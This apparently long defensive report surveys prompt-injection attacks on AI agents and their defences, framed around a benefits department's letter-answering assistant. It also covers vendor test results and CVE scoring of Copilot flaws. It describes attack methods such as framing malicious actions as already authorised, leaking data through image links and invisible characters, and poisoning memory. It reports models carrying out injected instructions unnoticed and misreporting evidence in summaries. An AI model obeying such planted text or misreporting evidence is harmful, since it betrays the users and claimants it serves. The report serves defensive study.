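
| Test of PIGuard | Protected model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |

In the Qwen3-4B test, adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time with no defence, and PIGuard did not measurably reduce that rate. A resistant model can make a weak detector look effective. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence added to that model would seem to work.

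Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. They sorted requests by how much each left to outside content. An instruction to change an address to a stated new one leaves nothing open, an instruction to pay a bill leaves the amount and the payee to the document, and an instruction to do everything on a to-do list leaves the action itself open. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request was fully specified and in 54.2% of cases where it left the action open. When a user asks the agent to act on a document, as a caseworker does by telling an assistant to deal with a letter, an injection can pass for ordinary content.

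Some newer detectors try to identify what caused an agent's action. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats each step of the agent's work with the commanding language in the outside text toned down. If the agent no longer attempts the action, *AttriGuard* treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the action. No fixed attack got past this check. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for rival defences. The check roughly doubles the amount of text the model has to process.

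AttriGuard is not designed to stop attacks that work through text alone, such as one that makes an agent write a biased review. It would therefore not protect the department from a letter that makes the assistant misreport a claimant's evidence. Most tests of agents have a similar gap, since they check for forbidden actions and provide little evidence about slanted summaries.

### Do better models resist better?

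INFUSE compares 19 models on a larger scale. Agents worked through a command line on 40 realistic computing tasks, such as fixing errors and organising files, while Nguyen and colleagues planted 56 kinds of attack in the material the agents read. The tests produced 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no defence. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and software separately checked for traces of success, such as a stolen file. Averaged over the models, the success rate for undefended attacks was 19.6% by the language model's judgement and 15.4% by the software check.

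| Model, with no added defence | Attacks that succeeded, by the judge | Attacks that succeeded, by software checks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
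| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

The judge's figure for successful attacks is lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as a sign of resistance. The model's runs repeatedly hit a spending limit and stopped early. The software checks found more than three times as many successful attacks on the model as the judge did. The judge agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

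More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed injected instructions about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. It often treated them as a necessary part of the job, carried them out, and then finished the user's task. A caseworker would receive a good draft and have no reason to suspect anything. Models refused in at most 1% of runs, so a refusal would rarely alert anyone to the attack.

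Part of the difference between models may come from how many steps they take. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, perhaps because they read more of the planted material. A model can therefore look safe partly because it gives up early. The correlation across models was moderate, at about 0.5, and it disappeared across runs of the same model.

### Training against an attacker that learns

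A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn only to recognise that list, so a natural remedy is to train it against an attacker that keeps changing. In RETA, short for "reasoning-enabled task alignment", He and colleagues first train an attacking model, which earns a reward when an injection works and a further reward when its strategy differs from earlier ones. Without the second reward, the attacker tends to repeat whatever worked first, and the defending model learns little.

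The defending model then trains on the successful attacks and is rewarded for ignoring the injected task and completing the user's. It must also write out its reasoning before each action, and a judge rewards it for checking that the action follows from the user's request. However many times an attacker rewords a letter, the caseworker's request stays the same, which gives the model a stable point of comparison.

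He and colleagues tested RETA with six kinds of automated adaptive attack:

| Average success of adaptive attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 3.75% |

The training slightly reduced the share of tasks the models completed when nobody was attacking. Qwen3-4B fell from 61.9% to 60.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.5% to 45.4%. The written reasoning also makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

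RETA's averages come from few runs. Each of the six kinds of attack ran on 40 cases, for 240 runs per model. On Llama 3.1 8B, RETA's 3.75% is nine successful attacks and MetaSecAlign's 5.0% is twelve, a difference of only three. RETA's lead on Qwen3-4B is much clearer, at seven successful attacks (2.9%) against thirty.

RETA's attack success rate of 3 to 4% is not comparable with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached against MetaSecAlign. In RETA's test, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded only 12.5% and 5.0% of the time, which suggests that they were much weaker or that the conditions were less favourable to them. No people tried to break RETA, although human attackers were the most successful in the earlier study. In several of RETA's failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

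*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and the defender at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other's improvements. It also brings back earlier versions of both to keep the defender resistant to old attacks. On a model with 9 billion parameters, the attack success rate over 1,187 adaptive cases fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks the model completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. The test used the same trained attacker for every defence. That attacker could revise its injections during a task, but a new attacker trained against the finished model would be a harder test.

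OpenAI has applied the idea to a commercial model. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, took about as much computing power to train as the company uses for the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public competition that were not part of the training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the injections that human competitors had written for those scenarios, although the competitors had been targeting older models.

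For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with whole groups of tasks, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model's resistance on these sets ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors account for some of the failures. The model's failure rate can therefore be below 4% or close to 50%, depending on which of its developer's tests a buyer looks at. The team describes the problem as "far from solved".

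### How far developers' figures can be compared

Developers now publish injection results with many of their models, usually in a safety report called a system card. The results have improved quickly. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attackers succeeded on browsing tasks in 80.4% of test environments with Claude Opus 4.6, and in only one of 148 with Mythos Preview two months later. Anthropic also reports that, in tests of agent safety, Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, improved most on its predecessor in resisting injection.

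| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General test of indirect injection | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same | 100 | 4.8% to 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
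| GPT-5.6 | Competition scenarios, attacked by GPT-Red | Several, averaged | Below 4% |

The table can't be used to rank Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 because their testers used different attackers and counted attempts differently. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker in its test, which probably helped the model, but it ran the test without its products' additional protections. The Gray Swan results are more useful for comparing Anthropic's models, since each faced the same test with 15 attempts. The Decoder gives rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

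A model's resistance to injection depends as much on the kind of work it does as on the model itself. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, but the same model was easy to attack when it worked through a screen. GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A department whose assistant reads letters needs the figure for outside content, even if the supplier advertises the one for chat.

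The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the true attack success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of producing no successes, so the test can't rule out a rate of 1 or 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of alignment tests that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

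INFUSE reports success rates from 17.6% to 41.9% for four models in Google's Gemini family. All four are older than the company's current best, and most are smaller, so their scores are a poor guide to Gemini 4. Figures for the other companies also go out of date within months. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has run injection tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 since it released Opus 5. A buyer needs the result for the exact version on offer, along with the number of attempts, the kind of task and whether the safeguards were on.

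Even that result may not carry over to a department's own service. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test software and repeated them, with the same models, in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. The commercial software made these attacks less effective, but the attacks had not been adapted to it, and a department's own software could make other attacks more effective. The department therefore has to test the whole assistant, using letters like the ones it receives, and at least one tester should know exactly which defences are in place.

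## What can the surrounding system do when the model is fooled?

Training and filters make injection less likely to work but can't rule it out, so David C advises developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards. These are ordinary software checks, with no language model in them, that limit what the system can do. For example, if the search software blocks access to a second claimant's file, it will still do so after a letter has fooled the model.

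David C also passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An office wouldn't let a stranger search its case files, so a model reading that stranger's letter shouldn't be able to search them either.

### Dropping to the letter-writer's privileges

In the benefits department's planned correspondence assistant, the search checks only what the caseworker may open, which includes 60,000 ordinary claims. Under this rule, it would also check what the letter-writer may see:

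files the model may open = files the caseworker may open ∩ files the letter-writer may see

The symbol ∩ means the files on both lists. For most claimants, those are their own claim and the published guidance. Ordinary software has to choose the case before it calls the model, by reading the reference number and comparing the sender's details with the record. If the model chose the case, the sender could write instructions in the letter for which one to choose.

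This rule makes some routine work impossible. If a landlord or carer writes about a claim they have no right to see, the assistant could draft only a general reply. A claim file also holds old letters from doctors, employers and former partners. If the model's privileges dropped again each time it read one, it could do very little in a complicated case. A department would probably apply the rule strictly to which file the model can open and use finer controls within that file.

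Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick check for the same problem. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change something or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. The properties resemble Willison's conditions for data theft, but they also cover an agent that damages records without sending anything out.

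The correspondence assistant has all three properties. It has to read letters to answer them, and it needs access to claims to explain why a payment was late. That leaves controlling its actions, for example by holding each draft until a caseworker approves it. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if users approve requests without reading them.

### Six ways to divide the work

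An agent is easier to control if it doesn't need to do everything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility. All follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
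|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the user's own request contains the injection |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document sorted wrongly |
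| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words from the prompt once they have served their purpose | Influence the steps before the removal |

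The department could use map-reduce to sort a day's post. A separate model call would check whether each letter reports a change of address, and software would accept only "yes" or "no" as the answer. A letter containing injected instructions could end up in the wrong pile, but it could not affect any other letter.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find that a fixed plan makes an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the sender of an email should seldom decide which tools the assistant uses. But the plan doesn't protect the content of the reply. If the user is answering the attacker, a hidden instruction could make the assistant look up extra information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

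### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the dual-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The design stops an injection from changing the plan, but not from changing a value the plan uses, such as the address a message goes to. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on those values.

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to draft a reply confirming the new address in letter 4471. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

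1. A trusted model receives the caseworker's request but not the letter. It writes a plan as a short program in a cut-down version of the Python language:

```
letter  = open_letter(4471)
address = reader("What is the new address?", letter)
reply   = fill_template("address changed", address)
save_draft(reply, case=caseworkers_case)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At the second line it gives the letter to another model, the "reader", which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer under the name "address", and the trusted model never sees it.
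3. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with who may read it. The reply contains the address, so the reply's tag shows that part of it came from the letter.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which is a short function written by the developer. The policy for saving drafts might accept wording from a letter but require the case number to come from the caseworker. If a value breaks the policy, the interpreter can block the call or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

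A hidden instruction in the letter may fool the model that reads it into returning a false address. But it can't add a line to the program, because the program already exists and the trusted model doesn't read the letter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes the injection's remaining power as the ability to change a variable's value. The policies are there to check those values.

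This is stronger protection than a low attack success rate because, if the policies are right, no rewording of the letter can make the interpreter run a forbidden action. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and welcomed CaMeL as an exception.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the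 undefended agent. The drop in completed tasks can be larger with other models. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the models it also reduced the share of completed tasks more than any other defence.

The guarantee has several gaps:

- **Misleading text.** CaMeL doesn't try to stop an injection that only changes what a summary says.
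- **The user's request.** CaMeL trusts it completely. A caseworker who pastes a paragraph from a letter into the request gives the letter-writer a way to influence the plan.
- **Wrong or incomplete policies.** *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that a series of permitted steps can add up to a leak. One rule might let the assistant copy claim details into a case note, and another might let it attach case notes to letters.
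- **Side channels.** Suppose a program sends an email only if a claimant's file mentions an illness. The email reveals the illness by arriving, even if it is blank. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

The trusted model also has to write the plan without seeing the letter. That works for "confirm the new address" but not for "deal with this letter", where the right steps depend on the letter's contents.

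### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES handles some of those requests. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter label:

- trusted result = every input is trusted
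- readers of result = readers of input 1 ∩ readers of input 2

Suppose a letter makes the assistant put a neighbour's details into a draft reply. The software labels each claim as readable only by caseworkers and the person who made it. Only caseworkers may read a draft made from both the letter-writer's claim and the neighbour's, so the software blocks it from being sent to the letter-writer. The software doesn't have to recognise the neighbour's details in the text, because the draft's label depends on what went into it.

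FIDES normally hides untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but the planning model can choose to open it. The whole conversation then becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any action that requires a trusted decision. To avoid this, the planning model can ask a second model a question with a restricted answer. If the second model must classify a letter as one of eight types, its answer carries only three bits, which is too little to hold an instruction. Malicious text in the letter can still cause the second model to choose the wrong type.

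Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a fixed attack. A simple agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injections. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding untrusted text, and to none once the software also enforced the policies. The safety came at a high price in ordinary work, even when nobody was attacking:

| Kind of task | No defence | Policies on a simple agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
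| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In many of the failed banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and do what it said, which the policies forbid. The right action depended on what the agent read in 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks. An assistant that has to work out what each letter requires is probably more like the banking agent. A better model makes fewer mistakes but still can't do tasks the policies forbid. On the travel tasks, FIDES's score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1. The test did not include the restricted answers, which might have let the agent complete some of the blocked tasks.

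All of this depends on someone labelling the data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. In a benefits department, scanned letters, old case notes and the assistant's own saved drafts would all need labels, since each can contain a claimant's words.

### Permission rules for each tool

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can sit between an existing agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent is based on the principle of least privilege, which means allowing only what the task requires. For letter 4471, the rules might allow the assistant to open case 4471 and save a draft there.

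In Progent, a language model writes rules for which calls are allowed, based on the user's request, and can change them as the work proceeds. It might therefore read an injection and add a rule that allows a call the attacker wants. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent automatically accepts changes that tighten the rules, but changes that widen them need approval. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo test widened the rules.

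Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test automatically approved every change that widened the rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On ASB, another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not address attacks that affect only the agent's text.

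### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of these results come from tests using attacks that predate the defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and trained models also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each one. The twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested did not include CaMeL, FIDES or Progent.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their attack described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. They repeated the whole test three times:

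| Attack success rate | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the fixed one, but it may have been weak. Describing the action as routine made the injection sound less like a command, so the agent was less likely to follow it. The team tried only one hand-written style of attack on eight user tasks per category. The office tasks, which are closest to a caseworker's work, provide no evidence about Progent because the undefended model ignored every injection in them. The team works at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle and so has an interest in the result.

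Under the fixed attack, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% against the detector PIGuard. Progent also reduced task completion much less in this test, by at most 7 percentage points, perhaps because a stronger model wrote the rules. Together, the two tests are fairly good grounds for preferring rules on actions to filters on text. Neither test included a well-resourced attacker who knows the rules and looks for ways to do harm through permitted actions.

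### Closing the ways out

Rules on tool calls don't cover data that leaves when a browser loads an image. The earlier attacks on Copilot got past lists of approved sites by using a trusted site as a relay, so the department needs a stricter link filter. The filter could delete any link whose full address doesn't exactly match one on a list of published guidance pages, so that an attacker can't add a claimant's name to the end of a permitted address. Meta suggests a similar limit for an AI travel agent, which may visit addresses that trusted sources return but not ones it has constructed itself.

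The safest way to display a draft is as plain text, with images and clickable links turned off. The software has to turn them off before any part of the answer reaches the browser, because SearchLeak sent its data while Copilot was still writing. It can also remove invisible characters, which blocks the hidden-text route that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends controls on where the agent's software can send data, as well as on what the agent may read. The department can set its firewall so that the assistant's server reaches only the case system, the log store and the model provider. This would stop a program on that server from contacting an attacker. It would not stop requests from a caseworker's browser. It also would not stop requests from the provider's servers, so the department should turn off any web search or code-running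 feature the provider offers.

These controls barely limit the correspondence assistant's work, because it doesn't need to browse the web. They are much harder to apply to a research assistant that has to open unfamiliar pages.

### Human approval and the tired reviewer

In the planned service, the reply itself can leak data, and a caseworker decides whether to send it. People are poor at this kind of checking when they have to do it all day. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes "confirmation fatigue", in which frequent requests lead people to approve actions without careful thought.

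A caseworker who reads 50 drafts a day will read about 11,000 in a working year. If one letter in 10,000 contained a successful injection, the caseworker would see about one a year and would have little reason to expect it on any given day.

One remedy is to ask less often. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals an agent using o3-mini would need for the AgentDojo tasks it completed:

| Design | Approvals needed |
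|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 |
| Approval only when labels show a policy problem | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 |

The agents completed similar shares of the tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would catch every malicious action, so the figures measure how much work the labels save, not whether people make better decisions when they see fewer requests.

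The Prudentia design can also ask a person to approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This could be dangerous for the department, because a letter may contain white text that the caseworker can't see. The approval screen would have to show the exact text the model receives, including anything hidden on the page.

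A good approval screen also shows what the action will do. OpenAI recommends giving reviewers the proposed change, the record it affects and the destination, instead of just the name of a familiar tool. For a draft reply, software could highlight every name, address and account number and mark those that do not appear in the letter-writer's file, so the caseworker has something specific to check. Kolluri and colleagues caution that attackers may try to manipulate what the screen shows, so the warnings should come from labels and records and never from the model's own explanation.

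### Logging failed attempts

An attacker seldom gets an injection right the first time. David C therefore advises teams to log enough to notice suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, and to respond to failed tool calls, which may be the early stages of an attack.

Strict permissions make these failures easier to spot. In the original design, a request for another claimant's file looks like normal work, because the caseworker is allowed to open it. Once the assistant is limited to one case, the software refuses the same request and can send an alert that identifies the letter. A single refusal may have an innocent cause, such as a claimant mentioning a partner's claim. If several letters under different names trigger similar refusals, that would be a reason to stop processing them and read the originals.

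OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which tool the agent tried to use, the tool's target, any approval or refusal, and the result. Investigators can then tell a blocked attempt from a successful one. They also need to be able to stop the agent and cancel its access separately, because its login token may still work after it stops.

Full logs would create another store of medical and financial details. OpenAI suggests removing or minimising sensitive content, which conflicts with David C's suggestion to keep complete inputs and outputs. The department could keep the full text for a few weeks with very limited access, and keep the record of tool calls for longer. Neither record will trigger an alert if an injection only changes a summary, because no tool call fails.

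### A safer correspondence assistant

The department doesn't need all of CaMeL or FIDES to use their main ideas. When a letter arrives, software finds the matching case and gives the assistant access to that case alone. A model with no tools assigns the letter to one of eight types, and ordinary code decides which parts of the claim each type requires. Another model call drafts the reply. Each part of this design also limits the work the assistant can do:

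| Measure | What it prevents | What work it forbids or slows |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the letter-writer's case only | Another claimant's file reaching the draft | Letters about several claims, or from landlords and carers |
| Fixed steps for each type of letter | A letter choosing which tools the assistant uses | Unusual letters, which go to a caseworker |
| A check on who may read each source | Sending the writer material from a file they may not see | Replies that draw on someone else's confidential evidence |
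| Plain-text drafts and exact link matching | Data leaving through an image or a link | Formatted drafts and links to new pages |
| Outbound network block | The assistant's server contacting an attacker | Looking up outside websites |
| Approval before saving or sending | Some false or misdirected replies | Fully automatic replies |
| Alerts on refused tool calls | Repeated attempts going unnoticed | None, but staff must investigate the alerts |

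The protection from limiting the assistant to one case depends on the identity check, which a fraudster might pass with a claimant's reference number, name and date of birth. The department can reduce this risk by sending replies only to the address already on file and confirming any change of address through a separate channel. The limit also stops a dishonest caseworker from using the assistant to search for an acquaintance, although the caseworker can still open the file directly.

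A false summary is the hardest risk to reduce, because a claimant's letter about their own case can make the assistant misreport the evidence without involving any forbidden file, tool or web address. The assistant could quote the letter for each point in its summary, and software could check that the quotations appear there. That would catch invented evidence but not the omission of an inconvenient medical report. The department could let the assistant draft confirmations of a new address, where mistakes are easy to see, and have caseworkers read the evidence themselves when a decision depends on it.

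## Where are flaws in models and AI software published?

Every safeguard in the benefits department's assistant runs on software that other organisations wrote, from the search index to the model itself. The department can test how the assistant handles hostile letters, but it is unlikely to find a flaw deep in a supplier's code. To learn of such flaws, it depends on advisories, which are published notices that describe a product's security flaw, list the affected versions and advise what to do. The system for publishing advisories developed around software that customers install and update themselves. It only partly covers cloud services and barely covers models.

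### From a private report to a public record

People who find a flaw normally report it privately to the vendor and wait for a fix before publishing details that attackers could use. The flaw may also receive a CVE identifier, a public reference number that lets vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, has run the CVE list since 1999. The list began with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

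MITRE lets several hundred other organisations assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) lists Microsoft as one of them. Such a vendor decides whether a flaw in its product gets a number, writes the description and usually gives the first severity score.

For example, Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2026-42824 for the flaw used in SearchLeak, a one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, on 30 April 2026 and published the record on 4 June, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). Customers can't read any details under a reserved number until the record is public. The description in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is a single sentence about a "command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network, with no mention of links, images or language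 models. Customers learned how the attack worked when Varonis published its research on 15 June.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies every CVE record. NIST adds details to some records, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the NVD's copy of the SearchLeak record was still "Undergoing Analysis" on 5 June. NIST added its own score and the product names three days later.

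CISA, the US cyber security agency, adds a short assessment to many CVE records. For SearchLeak, it recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could not be automated and a partial technical impact, according to *CVE-2026-42824*, a copy of the record on the site Exploit Intel. CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used. A listed flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear action for customers. Customers have nothing left to do once a vendor has repaired a cloud service, so the absence of such a flaw from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody exploited it.

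### How one click changes a score

Most records include a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 calculated from how an attacker exploits a flaw and what the flaw affects. In version 3.1 of the system, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one security boundary is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

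C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. V, X, P and U describe the attack. For SearchLeak, V is 0.85 because the attack works over a network, X is 0.77 because it isn't complex, and P is 0.85 because the attacker needs no account. U is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not.

SearchLeak affects only confidentiality, and that loss is rated high, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Microsoft decided that the attack required user interaction, which makes the exploitability 2.84 and the score 6.5. NIST decided that it didn't, which raises the exploitability to 3.89 and the score to 7.5. This difference moves the flaw from "Medium" to "High", as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) also explains.

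The Next Web disputed the higher figure and reported that the NVD gave 6.5 as well. The change log in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of the record on the site CVEfeed, shows that Microsoft's assessment arrived on 4 June and that NIST added a different one on 8 June. Microsoft's assessment fits the attack better, because the victim had to click a link.

Microsoft nevertheless labelled SearchLeak "Critical". That label belongs to a separate scale of Microsoft's own, which rates the worst result an attack could have. The two scales can put the same flaws in a different order:

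| Copilot flaw | CVE identifier | Microsoft's CVSS score | Microsoft's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure flaw, March 2026 | CVE-2026-24299 | 5.3 | Critical |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 | Critical |
| "AI command injection", March 2026 | CVE-2026-26133 | 7.1 | Important |
| ReLeak, through code | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | Critical |
| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | 8.8 | Critical |

The March entries come from STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), and the ReLeak figures come from Faisal. The flaw scored 7.1 has a milder label than the one scored 5.3, although both let an outsider obtain confidential data.

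CoSnitch's score of 8.8 is also puzzling. Microsoft titled the record "Information Disclosure", but also rated the loss of integrity and availability as high. Counting only the loss of confidentiality, the formula would give 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's score. CoSnitch could plant false instructions in Copilot's memory, which may explain the integrity rating, but it is less clear how the flaw could make the service unavailable.

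Some databases also show an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SearchLeak's score was 0.5%, but Microsoft had already repaired the service, so the figure has no practical meaning for customers.

### How long the Copilot repairs took

A CVE record usually includes its publication date but not the date the finder first contacted the vendor, so a customer has to look elsewhere to work out how long a repair took.

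| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | By 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, through code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| ReLeak, through generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks |
| ReLeak, through images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

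The Reprompt dates come from The Next Web, and the ReLeak dates from Faisal. *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a notice from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team (Sri Lanka CERT), dates the CoSnitch report to December 2025. Microsoft's own record does not confirm that date. Microsoft published the record on 18 August with a note that it had already fully repaired the flaw, so the repair may have come somewhat earlier.

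Microsoft credited three people with finding CoSnitch, including one of its own employees and one at Varonis. If they found it independently, an attacker could also have found it during those months.

The ReLeak records were even less helpful. Microsoft had repaired all three flaws by the time Simonovich announced the attacks on 3 December. But two of the three CVE identifiers were still only reserved, according to Faisal. A department that looked up those two would have found no description, score or product name, so the news coverage contained more information than the official list.

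### Other databases, and catalogues of attack types

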